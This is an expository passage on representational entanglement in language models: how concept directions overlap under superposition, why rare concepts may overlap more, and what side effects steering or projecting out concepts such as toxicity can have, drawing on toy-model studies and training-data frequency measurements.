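# Representational entanglement in language models: rare concepts and the side effects of controlling them

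## Concept directions, overlap and the claim about rare concepts

Representational entanglement is the overlap between the ways a language model encodes two different concepts in its internal state. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Its internal state consists of long lists of numbers that carry information about the text so far, such as its language, its topic, or whether one speaker is insulting another. Researchers can often find a distinct pattern in these numbers for each property, but the patterns share the same numbers, so changing one may alter others. Developers who edit these numbers to control a model, for instance to make abusive replies less likely, therefore risk damaging something they meant to leave alone.

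One claim about entanglement is that concepts which rarely appear in the training data end up with patterns that overlap more with those of other concepts, and that this overlap makes the rare concepts hard to suppress without harming the model's understanding of related subjects. If the claim is right, a developer who filters most of a harmful subject out of the training data could make what remains of it harder to control.

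### Activations and concept directions

A model first splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns each token a vector, an ordered list of numbers. Layers then revise these vectors one after another, using the surrounding tokens, and the model turns the final vector into probabilities for the next token. A token's activation is its vector at a given layer. Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) studied two of Meta's Llama models in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*. An activation has 3,072 numbers in the small model and 8,192 in the large one.

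An activation of 3,072 numbers is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. A concept direction is a vector of length one in that space, used to read or change how strongly a concept is present. To read the concept, one takes the dot product of the activation and the direction by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) describes the same operation as splitting the activation into a part along the concept direction and a part at right angles to it. The length of the first part measures how strongly the concept is present.

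The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that concepts correspond to directions. Early support came from word vectors, where subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a result close to "queen". Braun distinguishes a weak version, in which some concepts have approximate directions, from a strong version, in which nearly all do, and judges the strong version almost certainly false for current language models. Claims about angles between concepts require only that those particular concepts have approximate directions.

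The simpler of the two common ways to find a direction is the difference of group means, which is the average activation over texts that express the concept minus the average over texts that do not. Kozlowski and Boutyline built an axis for goodness this way from ten pairs of antonyms such as "good" and "bad". *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) uses a variant on a larger scale. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. They then averaged the activations over each emotion's stories and subtracted the average across all emotions.

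The other way is to train a probe, a simple classifier that detects the concept from activations. The probe is usually a logistic regression, which estimates the probability that the concept is present as σ(w · h + b), where h is the activation, w is a list of learned weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The direction is w scaled to length one.

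A difference of means and a probe can give different directions for the same concept. The difference of means measures how activations move when the concept appears, including any movement due to things that tend to appear with it. A probe's weights are chosen to best separate examples with the concept from those without it, and may point partly away from a correlated concept to do so. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) argues that the two are different kinds of mathematical object, and that this alone means adding a probe's weights to an activation can disturb other concepts. A direction's label may also be wrong. According to *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026), directions for broad properties such as correctness or social bias in question answering may reflect how the model spreads its probability over the possible answers, in which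 case the label would mislead. Any figure for the overlap between two concepts therefore depends on which method found their directions and on what those directions represent.

### Superposition and the measure of entanglement

A space of 3,072 dimensions has room for at most 3,072 directions that are all at right angles to one another. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) notes that a language model has to represent more than fifty thousand tokens, as well as abstract concepts, in at most a few thousand dimensions. Models do this through superposition, which means storing more concepts than the space has dimensions, so that their directions cannot all be at right angles. This works because a high-dimensional space has room for an enormous number of directions that are almost at right angles. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022)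 clearly demonstrated this older idea in small networks.

Overlap between concept directions causes interference. When one concept is present, the readings of concepts with overlapping directions also move slightly, as if those concepts were faintly present. A model can tolerate this because any given text contains only a few of all possible concepts. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) gives bounds on the number of dimensions needed. If at most k out of m concepts are present at once, a number of dimensions proportional to k² log m is enough to read every concept with a linear probe to a fixed accuracy. The total number of concepts can therefore grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, but doubling the number present at once requires about four times the dimensions.

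The usual measure of overlap is the cosine of the angle between two directions, which for vectors of length one equals their dot product. It is 1 when they coincide, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they are opposite. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, define the entanglement of a concept i as its largest absolute cosine with any other concept j:

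Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all j ≠ i

The measure uses the absolute value of the cosine because opposite directions are as entangled as identical ones. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the directions for joy and sadness have a negative cosine, so a push towards joy also lowers the reading for sadness. Replacing "sadness" on the list with its antonym would change the sign of the cosine without changing the model, and a measure of entanglement should not depend on such relabelling.

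Because the score is a maximum, it depends on which other concepts are on the list, and adding concepts can raise it but never lower it. Some of the score is due to chance. Two random directions in 3,072 dimensions typically have an absolute cosine of around 0.02, but the largest between one direction and thirty random others would be about 0.04, and with fifty thousand others about 0.08. Real concepts often exceed these levels. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, compared 28 directions, such as kind–cruel and foolish–wise, in the token vectors of Google's Gemma-3-12B. Many pairs had cosines below 0.05, but many others had cosines between 0.1 and 0.3, more than crowding alone would lead us to expect.

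Crowding also doesn't determine which concepts overlap most. The Welch bound says that the largest absolute cosine between any two of N directions in M dimensions is at least √((N − M) / (M(N − 1))). For three directions in a plane, this minimum is 0.5, and spacing the three lines evenly, 60 degrees apart, gives every concept that score. If the lines are instead at 0, 80 and 100 degrees, the first concept has an entanglement of only 0.17, while the other two, now 20 degrees apart, have 0.94. The claim about rare concepts is partly that training gives common concepts the directions with less overlap and rare concepts the directions with more.

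### The arithmetic of side effects

A two-dimensional example shows why overlap might matter for control. Suppose the first concept has direction v₁ = (1, 0) and the second has direction v₂ = (0.6, 0.8), with a cosine of 0.6 between them. For an activation of (1, 1), the reading of the first concept is 1 and that of the second is 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4. Steering changes a model's behaviour while it runs by adding to or removing from its activations along a direction. A step of size 2 along v₁ moves the activation to (3, 1). The first reading rises to 3, as intended, but the second also rises by 1.2, to 2.6. This unintended shift equals the step size times the cosine.

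If the cosine is 0.1 instead, v₂ is roughly (0.1, 0.995), and the same step raises the second reading by 0.2, from about 1.1 to 1.3.

Suppression often works by projection, which subtracts the activation's entire component along v₁ so that the first concept's reading becomes zero. If a text contains only the second concept and its activation is v₂ = (0.6, 0.8), the first concept has a reading of 0.6 even though it is absent, which is interference. Projection leaves (0, 0.8), and the second concept's reading drops from 1 to 0.64. In general, the reading drops to 1 − c², where c is the cosine between the two directions. The loss therefore grows with the square of the overlap, whereas the side effect of a steering step grows in direct proportion to it. For cosines between 0.1 and 0.3, removing a single direction lowers the other concept's reading by 1% to 9%. This loss is mild, though it could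 add up if a developer removes many directions, and a long enough steering step can do considerable harm even at modest overlap.

All of this assumes that the model's later layers read the second concept along v₂ itself, and they may not. Garg and colleagues distinguish the vector that writes a concept into the activation from the probe that reads it out. In the example above, a probe with weights (0, 1.25) gives a reading of 1 for v₂ and 0 for v₁. A model that used this probe would register no side effect from a step along v₁, despite the cosine of 0.6. Interference comes from the product of one concept's probe with another concept's writing vector, and Garg and colleagues prove that writing vectors can be nearly parallel while every concept stays readable. This freedom largely disappears if all the vectors must have lengths close to one, and how much trained models use it is an open question.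 Experiments give mixed evidence on how well the cosine predicts side effects. Kozlowski and Boutyline found spillovers that grew with the cosine, whereas cosine similarity accounted for at most 23% of the variation in the side effects that Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*.

### Two links

The claim about rare concepts is that rarity in the training data makes a concept more entangled, and that this entanglement causes side effects when someone suppresses the concept. Li and colleagues apply both parts of the claim to toxicity, meaning abusive or hateful language. They hypothesize that because a filtered training corpus contains very little toxic text, the model may represent toxicity in a way that overlaps with unrelated but more common concepts. Strong steering against toxicity could then degrade the model's general abilities.

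Each link needs its own evidence, because either could hold without the other. Suppose that rarity doubles a concept's overlap from 0.05 to 0.1. The first link would then hold, but by the arithmetic above the loss from projection would rise only from 0.25% to 1%, a change few tests of a language model would detect. Alternatively, overlap might do serious damage whenever it is large, but depend on a concept's meaning and hardly at all on its frequency. The second link would then hold, but rare concepts would be no more affected than common ones.

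An experiment might also vary how often a concept appears in training and measure only the damage from suppressing it. Even a clear result would not show whether overlap caused the damage. A model trained on few examples of a concept may represent it faintly, or only in some contexts, and the direction a researcher extracts will then be partly noise. Steering along a noisy direction can harm a model even if the concept doesn't overlap with any other. To distinguish this explanation from entanglement, a study has to measure the overlap as well, and preferably change it while holding frequency fixed.

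### Accidental and meaningful overlap

Some overlap surely comes from limited space, but concepts can also overlap because they are related. Braun gives the example of toxicity and negative sentiment. Toxic text is usually negative in tone, so some entanglement between the two may be inherent. An intervention that reduces toxicity would then normally reduce negative sentiment too.

Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline also distinguish overlap that is an accident of superposition from overlap that reflects how attributes go together in language and thought. Their evidence favours the second explanation for the concepts they examined. The cosines between the concept directions correlated at 0.76 with the associations between the same attributes in a survey of 1,750 people. When they transformed the directions to make them more independent, the match between the model's placement of words and human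 ratings fell by about 20%, so reducing the overlap also removed some of the concepts' meaning.

Such overlap can even help a network perform its task. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained small networks to compress and restore records of which words occur in passages of text. The networks placed words that tend to occur together in related directions, so the presence of "December" contributed to the correct output for "Christmas". In this setting, interference between related words adds to the signal, provided the words do occur together in the passage being compressed.

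Accidental overlap is clearly a defect, because suppressing one concept should not change an unrelated one. Meaningful overlap can also be unwanted. The direction for gender often overlaps with those for professions because the training text associates them, and a developer may have good reason to remove this overlap even though it reflects the data accurately. The largest absolute cosine does not distinguish accidental from meaningful overlap. Sofroniew and colleagues found a high cosine between fear and anxiety, and a rare word for a kind of fear would presumably also score high because it is close in meaning to a more common word. A finding that rare concepts have high entanglement therefore supports the first link, in the sense that would worry a developer, only if they overlap with concepts to which they have no real connection.

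The evidence on the two links comes from several kinds of study, which differ mainly in what the researcher controls. Theory and toy models can fix a concept's frequency exactly and show why rarity might raise overlap, but they use networks far simpler than a language model. Studies of finished models relate a concept's frequency to the quality of its representation, but other differences between concepts can confound the comparison. Controlled pretraining adds or withholds data about a concept and compares the resulting models. Evidence on the second link comes more from interventions. These include steering; unlearning, which changes a trained model's weights to remove chosen knowledge; and concept erasure, which transforms activations so that a probe can no longer read a concept from them. The practical question is clearest in work on race and gender, where a developer wants to reduce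 a model's bias without destroying its ability to recognise the groups concerned.

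## Theory and toy models: why rarity might increase overlap

Crowding forces some concept directions to overlap, but it doesn't explain why rare concepts would overlap more than common ones. If they do, training must be responsible, and it could cause this in three ways. A network with limited capacity may use its best-separated directions for the most frequent concepts. A rare concept may also receive too few training updates to move its direction away from those it happened to overlap at the start. Or it may appear almost always with certain other concepts, so that separating them would reduce the training loss only slightly.

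These explanations call for different remedies. A wider network would relieve a shortage of capacity, for example, but it would not supply missing training examples. The explanations also make different predictions about which concepts a rare one will overlap with, which matters for control. If the direction for toxicity overlaps mainly with the directions for other obscure subjects, suppressing it may do damage that few users would notice. If it overlaps with common subjects, suppressing it could harm the model's general abilities.

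### How much overlap crowding forces

Li and colleagues ran a toy experiment with N = 12 concepts in M = 4 dimensions. For these numbers, the Welch bound is

√((12 − 4) / (4 × 11)) ≈ 0.43

The bound follows from a lower limit on total overlap. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) state in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that the squared cosines between N directions, summed over all ordered pairs, total at least N(N − M)/M. Here that minimum is 24, an average of 2 per concept. Dividing 2 by the eleven other concepts gives an average squared cosine of 0.18, whose square root is again 0.43.

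Twelve directions cannot quite reach this bound. Every pair would need the same absolute cosine, and Liu and colleagues note that at most M(M + 1)/2 directions can satisfy this condition, which is ten in four dimensions. But the four coordinate axes and the eight diagonals (1, ±1, ±1, ±1)/2 come close. Any two of these twelve directions have a cosine of 0, 0.5 or −0.5, so every concept has an entanglement of 0.5. Crowding therefore forces some overlap here, but no score has to exceed 0.5.

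The limit on the total also means that one concept can often gain separation only at the expense of others. If one of the twelve gets a dimension to itself, the other eleven must share three dimensions, and their Welch bound rises from 0.43 to 0.52. Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, measured this competition with a quantity that gives each concept its share of the available dimensions:

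Dᵢ = |wᵢ|⁴ / Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

Here wᵢ is the vector for concept i, and the sum includes the concept itself. The share is 1 when a concept overlaps with no others and falls towards 0 as its overlap with them grows. In the arrangement of axes and diagonals, every concept has a share of 1/(1 + 2) = 1/3, and the twelve shares add up to 4, the number of dimensions. Ivanov and colleagues trained 3,200 small networks with 1,024 concepts and between 16 and 512 dimensions, and found that the shares nearly always added up to almost the full number of dimensions, so the networks had little unused space. All the concepts in these runs were equally frequent, so the result doesn't show which concepts get larger shares when frequencies differ.

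### The cost of an overlapping pair

A short calculation suggests an answer. None of these papers makes it in this form, though it follows from the kind of error that Liu and colleagues trained their networks to minimise. Suppose that concepts i and j appear independently with probabilities pᵢ and pⱼ, that their directions have cosine c, and that the network reads each concept with a dot product. Whenever i appears, the reading of j shifts by c, which adds a squared error of c². This happens in a fraction pᵢ of texts. Whenever j appears, the reading of i shifts by the same amount, and this happens in a fraction pⱼ of texts. The expected cost of the overlap is therefore

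cost ≈ (pᵢ + pⱼ) c²

Suppose a common concept appears in 10% of texts and a rare one in 0.1%. At a cosine of 0.5, the overlap adds 0.05 to the loss for two common concepts, about 0.025 for a common and a rare one, and 0.0005 for two rare ones. A network that minimised this loss would put as much of its unavoidable overlap as it could on pairs of rare concepts.

This supports the first link, since rare concepts would be more entangled. But it conflicts with Li and colleagues' hypothesis that toxicity overlaps with unrelated but more common concepts. By this calculation, overlap with a common concept is penalized about fifty times as heavily as overlap with another rare one. Nearly all of the extra penalty comes from false alarms, because the common concept would raise the toxicity reading in one of every ten texts.

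False alarms may do little harm if the network hardly ever uses the toxicity reading. The original toy model of Elhage and colleagues can account for this because it weights the error on each concept by its importance. If an error on a rare concept counts for only a hundredth as much as an error on a common one, the loss from the common–rare overlap falls from 0.025 to 0.0005, which might well be low enough for a network to overlap the two. However, the loss for two rare concepts falls to 0.000005, so overlapping them still adds less loss.

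The formula also assumes that nothing filters out the false signals. Many networks contain a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, and Shi and colleagues describe a case where this filtering makes a large difference. Two concepts share a single dimension and point in opposite directions along it. When only one is present, the other's reading is negative, and the ReLU correctly sets it to zero. The network makes a mistake only when both are present and cancel out. For independent concepts, the expected error is then 2pᵢpⱼ, which is 0.0002 for the common–rare pair above and 0.000002 for the two rare concepts, so overlap between rare concepts again causes the least error.

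In this example both concepts have an entanglement of 1, the highest possible score, although the network recovers them almost perfectly. Entanglement can thus be much higher than the interference that actually occurs. A linear probe does much worse than the ReLU. It can explain only half of the variation in either concept, however rarely the two appear together, so a researcher who relied on a linear probe would underestimate how much information the network had stored.

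### Frequent and infrequent concepts in trained networks

Liu and colleagues trained autoencoders, networks that learn to compress and then reconstruct their input, on data in which they could set the frequency of every concept. Each input was a list of 1,000 numbers, most of them zero, that gave the strength of each concept in an imaginary text. The network compressed this list into between 10 and 100 dimensions, using the same vector to write a concept and to read it back, and then applied a ReLU. The i-th most frequent concept appeared with probability proportional to 1/i^α. All concepts were equally frequent when α was zero, and higher values made their frequencies more unequal.

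Ordinary weight decay, a training term that shrinks the weights, led the networks to represent only the most frequent concepts. Replacing it with a term that pulled the length of every concept's vector towards 1 gave every concept a direction. The lengths settled into two groups, slightly above 1 for the more frequent concepts and slightly below 1 for the rest. The group of longer vectors had about M²/2 members, where M is the network's number of dimensions. With 25 dimensions, that would be some 310 out of 1,000 concepts.

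The infrequent concepts also overlapped more than the frequent ones. Among the frequent concepts, the average squared cosine was close to the minimum allowed by the Welch bound, which is about 1/M when concepts greatly outnumber dimensions. Among the infrequent concepts, it was above 1/M in every network and near 1 in some, and adding dimensions sometimes did little to reduce it. Liu and colleagues picture the infrequent concepts as squeezed into a small region, where they overlap heavily with one another but only slightly with the frequent ones. The cost calculation predicts this pattern. However, Liu and colleagues proposed the arrangement without deriving it, and they consider two separate groups too simple because overlap may increase gradually as frequency falls.

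A lack of examples is unlikely to explain these results. Training ran for 20,000 steps with 2,048 new examples at each step, so with α = 1, even the rarest of the 1,000 concepts would have appeared about 5,500 times. In larger versions of the experiment, training for up to four times as long did not change the final error. The rare concepts probably overlapped because the network had too few dimensions.

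A follow-up, *Emergent Phases of Superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026), examined when a concept gets a direction at all. Representing a concept adds interference, while leaving it out adds an error each time it appears. In a narrow network, the interference would add more error than the omission, so some concepts end up with vectors of almost zero length. Above a critical width, every concept has a direction. This width is roughly proportional to E log(n/E), where n is the total number of concepts and E is the average number present at once. When concepts differ in frequency, the most common gain directions first as the network widens, and the rarest gain them last.

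Guo and colleagues also show that, among concepts that have directions, frequent ones receive a larger share of the dimensions. Their measure of this share, h, is close to that of Ivanov and colleagues. A concept's total overlap, the sum of its squared cosines with all the other concepts, is roughly 1/h. With 10,000 concepts in 1,000 dimensions, the average share is 0.1, so the total overlap is about 10. A concept with twice that share would have about half as much overlap.

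Entanglement may therefore increase with rarity only up to a point. As a concept becomes rarer, its direction first overlaps more with others, and then the network may stop representing it. A researcher could still compute a difference of means for a concept the network doesn't represent, but the result would reflect other things that tend to appear in the same texts.

It is uncertain how far these results carry over to language. Guo and colleagues' formulas for unequal frequencies are accurate only when the differences are small. In one of their main examples, the most frequent of 10,000 concepts was only about six times as common as the rarest. Liu and colleagues found that the frequency of tokens in real text falls roughly in proportion to 1/rank, which would make the first of 10,000 tokens about 10,000 times as common as the last. Frequent concepts also have longer vectors in Liu and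 colleagues' networks but shorter ones in Guo and colleagues'. The training term that pulled all lengths towards 1 in the earlier work may be part of the reason. The length of a concept's vector is therefore not a reliable sign of how entangled the concept is.

It is also unclear whether language models are short of dimensions in the same way. In a model with 3,072 dimensions, M²/2 is about 4.7 million, far more than the number of tokens in its vocabulary. If tokens were the only concepts, even rare ones might have well-separated directions. Limited capacity is a strong explanation only if a model represents many millions of concepts, and nobody knows how many it represents.

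### Too few training updates

A network starts training with random weights, so its directions initially overlap by chance. Each example then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on that example. Under the cost formula above, the pressure to reduce an overlap is the derivative of the cost with respect to c, which is 2(pᵢ + pⱼ)c. This pressure is about fifty times stronger when one concept appears in 10% of texts and the other in 0.1% than when both appear in 0.1%, so the rarer pair would need about fifty times as much training to separate to the same degree. Many training methods rescale their updates, so the real ratio could be quite different, but the rarer pair should still separate more slowly. Each appearance of a common concept gives the network an opportunity to correct a false signal for the rare one, while a chance overlap between two rare concepts can last because there are few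 such opportunities.

In earlier work by Lecomte and colleagues, summarised by Ivanov and colleagues, random starting weights could lead several concepts to share one neuron, and further training reinforced the sharing even though the network had enough room to keep them apart. This makes lasting accidental overlap more plausible, but the mechanism does not depend on rarity, so it supports only part of this explanation.

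Li and colleagues tested the effect of frequency directly in a toy experiment. They generated training data from three cyclic Markov chains. In a Markov chain, each symbol depends only on the previous one, and a cyclic chain repeats its symbols in a fixed order. The three chains used the same four symbols in different orders, for example A, B, C, D and A, C, B, D. Each chain produces four distinct sequences, one for each starting symbol, and the researchers treated each sequence as a concept, which gave the twelve concepts in the calculation above.

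The network was a four-layer transformer, the type of network used in most language models. Its residual stream, the vector that the layers revise in turn, had only four numbers. The researchers sampled one chain less often than the other two and varied its amount of data as a percentage of theirs. For each mixture, they trained ten networks from different random seeds, found the concept directions with probes, and calculated each concept's entanglement.

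When data on the undersampled chain was scarce, its sequences were more entangled than the rest. Their entanglement dropped sharply as the researchers added data, approaching the other sequences' level of about 0.8. This is good evidence for the first link in a toy setting, because the researchers varied the frequency directly and measured the resulting overlap. The result also motivated their later experiments with billion-parameter models.

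However, the level of 0.8 is a reason for caution. Twelve random directions in four dimensions would have an average entanglement of about 0.84, so even the well-sampled sequences were hardly better separated than random directions. They were also far from the 0.5 that a good arrangement allows. Since the score cannot exceed 1, rarity could raise it only from about 0.8 to 1. Random directions barely overlap in the thousands of dimensions of a language model, so the size of the effect in four dimensions is weak evidence of its size in a language model.

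The experiment does not identify the mechanism either. Adding data increased both the chain's share of the training set and how many of its examples the network saw, so either limited capacity or too few updates could explain the result. Training for longer on the same mixture could help distinguish them. If the gap closed, the rare sequences had lacked updates, whereas if it persisted, limited capacity would be more likely. Noisy probes for barely learned sequences are another possible explanation.

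The result also does not show whether the four rare sequences, all from the undersampled chain, overlapped with one another or with sequences from the common chains. Only overlap with the common chains would match the hypothesis about toxicity.

### Co-occurrence

The calculation treats concepts as independent, but words and subjects tend to appear together. Prieto and colleagues studied the effect of this using records of the 10,000 most frequent words, excluding function words, in 1.6 million Wikipedia passages. They compressed these records with an autoencoder that used the same vector to write and read each word and ended with a ReLU, as in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

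Their clearest example of constructive interference, in which related words add to one another's signal, is a group of words connected with the Beatles. These words were too rare to get nearly independent directions, and the network almost completely failed to reconstruct one of them when it was presented alone. In real passages, though, "Beatles" and the band members' surnames each had an R² above 0.5, meaning that the network captured more than half of the variation in whether the word was present. The surrounding words improved the reconstruction of "Beatles" in 81% of the passages that contained it. When similar words appeared without "Beatles", the ReLU helped suppress the false signal.

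Sharing directions in this way also allows smaller weights. If each word needs a vector of length one and the ReLU has to filter out the interference, the squared lengths of the vectors add up to about 10,000, the number of words. If the network relies entirely on patterns of co-occurrence, they need only add up to the number of dimensions, for example 800. Weight decay therefore favours overlap between related words. In the experiments, words formed clear clusters by meaning with 200 dimensions. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions, but weight decay restored them.

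Frequency affected how the network stored words, but less simply than the first link suggests. In a network with 800 dimensions, Prieto and colleagues tested whether a linear decoder could recover each word, with a threshold of 0.5. The linear decoder recovered the 522 most frequent words. Another 4,073 could be recovered only with a non-linear decoder. The remaining 5,405 fall into neither group, presumably because no method recovered them well enough.

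By definition, the words in both groups, the 522 and the 4,073, have overlapping directions. Common concepts can overlap considerably with little harm, at least while they keep appearing alongside the concepts they usually appear with. For example, no two month names had directions at right angles, yet a linear decoder recovered them with an R² of 0.98. The 4,073 words differed from the most frequent ones because a simple linear readout no longer worked for them. This failure could still matter for control, since most probes and steering methods are linear, but a measure based only on cosines might miss it.

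Overlap also depended on more than frequency. As the researchers gave the network more dimensions, the vectors for the months became nearly perpendicular to each other, while those for the first ten Roman numerals kept their ordered, overlapping arrangement. The two groups differ both in how often they appear and in which words they appear with, so we cannot tell from this comparison which difference mattered.

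Co-occurrence can make a rare concept overlap with a common one, as in a simple case that these papers do not work through. Suppose abuse occurs only in texts with a negative tone, and in 1% of those. Other concepts leave the network only one dimension for abuse and negativity, and it reads each with a plain dot product. The network then minimizes its error by pointing both vectors the same way, with a length of about 1 for negativity and 0.01 for abuse. A negative tone slightly raises the abuse reading because that is the best estimate the network can make.

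The cosine between the two vectors is 1 because the measure ignores their lengths. Abuse would look completely entangled with a more common concept, even though the network had hardly represented abuse. Li and colleagues suggest something similar about toxicity, except that they expect overlap with unrelated concepts. In these simple settings, limited capacity and too few updates make overlap more likely between rare concepts, while co-occurrence makes it more likely between related ones. None of these factors makes overlap more likely with concepts that are both common and unrelated.

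Ivanov and colleagues distinguish two kinds of interference, which correspond to accidental and meaningful overlap. Incidental interference arises when a network reuses the same dimensions for concepts that almost never appear together, such as marine biology and abstract algebra. Structural interference arises when relations between concepts make shared dimensions useful, as with the days of the week. Rare concepts are good candidates for incidental interference. Two independent concepts that each appear in 0.1% of texts would appear together in one text in a million, so confusing them would rarely increase the network's loss.

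Their theory also suggests that the damage from suppressing a concept might be contained. They prove that when a network uses its full capacity, meaning that the shares Dᵢ add up to the number of dimensions, the concepts divide into groups, and each concept overlaps only with others in its group. Their illustration places rock, paper and scissors at equal angles in a plane, and heads and tails in opposite directions along a line at right angles to it. Removing "heads" would destroy "tails" but not affect rock, paper or scissors. If rare concepts formed such groups, suppressing one would harm only its own group. In the trained networks, however, the groups were less cleanly separated when few concepts were present at once, which is the usual situation in language. Ivanov and colleagues have confirmed only in toy models that networks use their full capacity.

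### When overlapping directions can still be read separately

The autoencoders above use the same vector to write and read each concept, but language models can use separate ones. Shi and colleagues compare the two options for linear readouts, assuming that the directions are spread as evenly as possible and that all concepts vary equally and independently. With N concepts in M dimensions, the expected squared error from reading with the writing vectors is N/M times the error from the best separate readout. For twelve concepts in four dimensions, the best separate readout would cut the error to a third without changing the overlap between the writing vectors.

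Garg and colleagues use a simple construction to prove that nearly parallel writing vectors can stay readable. They start with a large set of vectors that are all nearly at right angles, and use each one both as the writing vector for a concept and as the probe that reads it. They then add three times a shared vector to every writing vector, and three times a different shared vector to every probe. If the shared vectors are nearly at right angles to each other and to the original set, these additions hardly change the readings, but they raise the cosine between any two writing vectors to about 0.9.

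The construction relies on vectors about 3.2 times as long as the originals. Limiting the length rules out substantial overlap only if the limit is tight. If every reading must be accurate to within 0.01 and no vector may be longer than 1.01, Garg and colleagues' bound allows cosines up to about 0.25. If the maximum length is 1.1, it allows cosines up to about 0.59. These are upper limits, and the cosines in a real network might be well below them.

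A component shared by all concepts would raise every cosine by a similar amount, so it could not explain why rare concepts overlap more than common ones. But the same freedom applies to individual pairs, so larger cosines among rare concepts need not mean that the network confuses them. A direct test would take the dot product of one concept's writing vector and the probe the network itself uses for the other. Li and colleagues' toy experiment instead compared the weights of the researchers' own probes with one another.

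## Measurements on trained models: frequency and the quality of a concept's representation

Researchers can set how often each concept appears in a toy model's data, but for a trained language model they have to count occurrences in the training text, which few developers publish. Studies of trained models therefore rely on a handful of open corpora and on things that are easy to count, mostly names and facts.

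### How often gender, race and aggression appear

Gender comes up often in English text. "He" and "she" are among the most common words in the language, and many other words, such as "mother" and "actress", also indicate gender. Race is harder to count because texts express it through names and dialects as well as explicit terms, and some of these are rare.

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined C4, a cleaned crawl of the English-language web with 365 million documents and 156 billion tokens. One cleaning step deleted every document containing a word from a blocklist of obscene and offensive terms. It removed about 8% of the documents but 21% of the tokens, presumably because long documents are more likely to contain a listed word.

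The researchers estimated each document's dialect with a statistical model built from 60 million tweets. The blocklist removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. African American English made up 0.07% of the documents that remained, and Hispanic-aligned English 0.09%. These figures imply that African American English accounted for only about 0.11% of documents before the blocklist. The blocklist made the dialect rarer, but most of its measured rarity came from the crawl and the other cleaning steps, or from the dialect model, which may not work well on text unlike tweets.

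The blocklist also removed documents that mentioned sexual orientation at a higher rate than documents that mentioned race or ethnicity. The researchers read a sample of the deleted documents and found nothing offensive or sexual in 22% of those that mentioned "lesbian" and 36% of those that mentioned "gay".

A word filter is a poor guide to how often aggression appears in the remaining text. In a sample of deleted documents, only 31% belonged to mainly sexual topics, and others dealt with medicine, law or politics. Hateful text that avoids the listed words passes through. The filter must have made slurs much rarer, but Dodge and colleagues did not measure how much aggressive text remained. The filter also had a side effect on T5, a language model trained on C4. T5's developers built its tokenizer from the filtered text, so the tokenizer splits "sex" into "s" and "ex".

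In *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models*, Wolfe and Caliskan (2021) counted how often 3,757 American first names appear in C4 and three other corpora, and labelled each name by the gender and racial group of most people who have it. The median white male name appeared about 163,000 times in C4, and the median Black male name about 126,000 times. For female names, the medians were 42,000 for white names, 17,000 for Black names and 13,000 for Hispanic names. Frequency therefore differed by gender at least as much as by race, and even the group with the least frequent names had a median in the thousands.

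### Linear maps for factual relations

The most thorough measurement of how the quality of a representation varies with frequency is in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025). The paper studies facts, which are easier to count than most concepts. For example, the number of passages that mention both Miles Davis and the trumpet is a fair estimate of how often the fact that he played it appears in the corpus.

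The researchers began with 25 relations, such as a country's capital or a person's mother, which involved 10,488 different subjects and objects. They dropped one relation, the continent of a landmark, because 74% of its answers were Antarctica. Their main models were OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B, with about one and seven billion parameters. OLMo's developers publish its training data and everything needed to reconstruct the order of training, so the researchers could search all 2 trillion tokens and count the training sequences that contained both terms of a pair. They did this for eight stages of training, from 41 billion tokens to 2 trillion. For a third model, GPT-J, they could count pairs only within whole documents.

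To test how simply a model represents a relation, they used a method by Hernandez and colleagues. A prompt gives a few completed examples and then an unfinished one, such as "Miles Davis plays the". Let s be the activation for "Miles Davis" at a middle layer, and let o be the final activation, from which the model predicts "trumpet". Many non-linear steps separate the two. The method asks whether one matrix W and one constant vector b can stand in for all of them, for every subject in the relation:

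o ≈ W s + b

The researchers estimated W by averaging the Jacobians from eight examples. A Jacobian records how much each number in o changes when any number in s changes slightly. They scored the resulting map on faithfulness and causality. Faithfulness is the share of cases in which the map gives the same answer as the model. Causality tests whether the map can be used to change the model's answer. For example, they ran the map backwards to find the change in s that should turn "trumpet" into "guitar", made that change, and checked whether the model then predicted "guitar". They relied mainly on causality because a model early in training may give the same answer to everything, which makes faithfulness easy to achieve.

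Causality correlated more strongly with how often a relation's subjects and objects appeared together (0.82) than with the frequency of the subjects alone (0.66) or the objects alone (0.59). Average causality exceeded 0.9 once the pairs in a relation had appeared together about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for OLMo-1B.

The toy experiments left open whether rare concepts suffer from limited capacity or from too few training updates, and these thresholds offer some evidence. Pairs that appear together 1,000 times in the first 41 billion tokens are about fifty times as frequent as pairs that take all 2 trillion tokens to reach the same count. If relations competed for capacity according to their frequency, the less frequent pairs should have a worse map. But relations tended to have high causality once they passed the threshold, whether early or late, which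 suggests that the rarer ones had lacked examples rather than capacity. Capacity may still matter, since the smallest model needed the most examples, but three models are too few to tell, and larger models may also learn more from each example.

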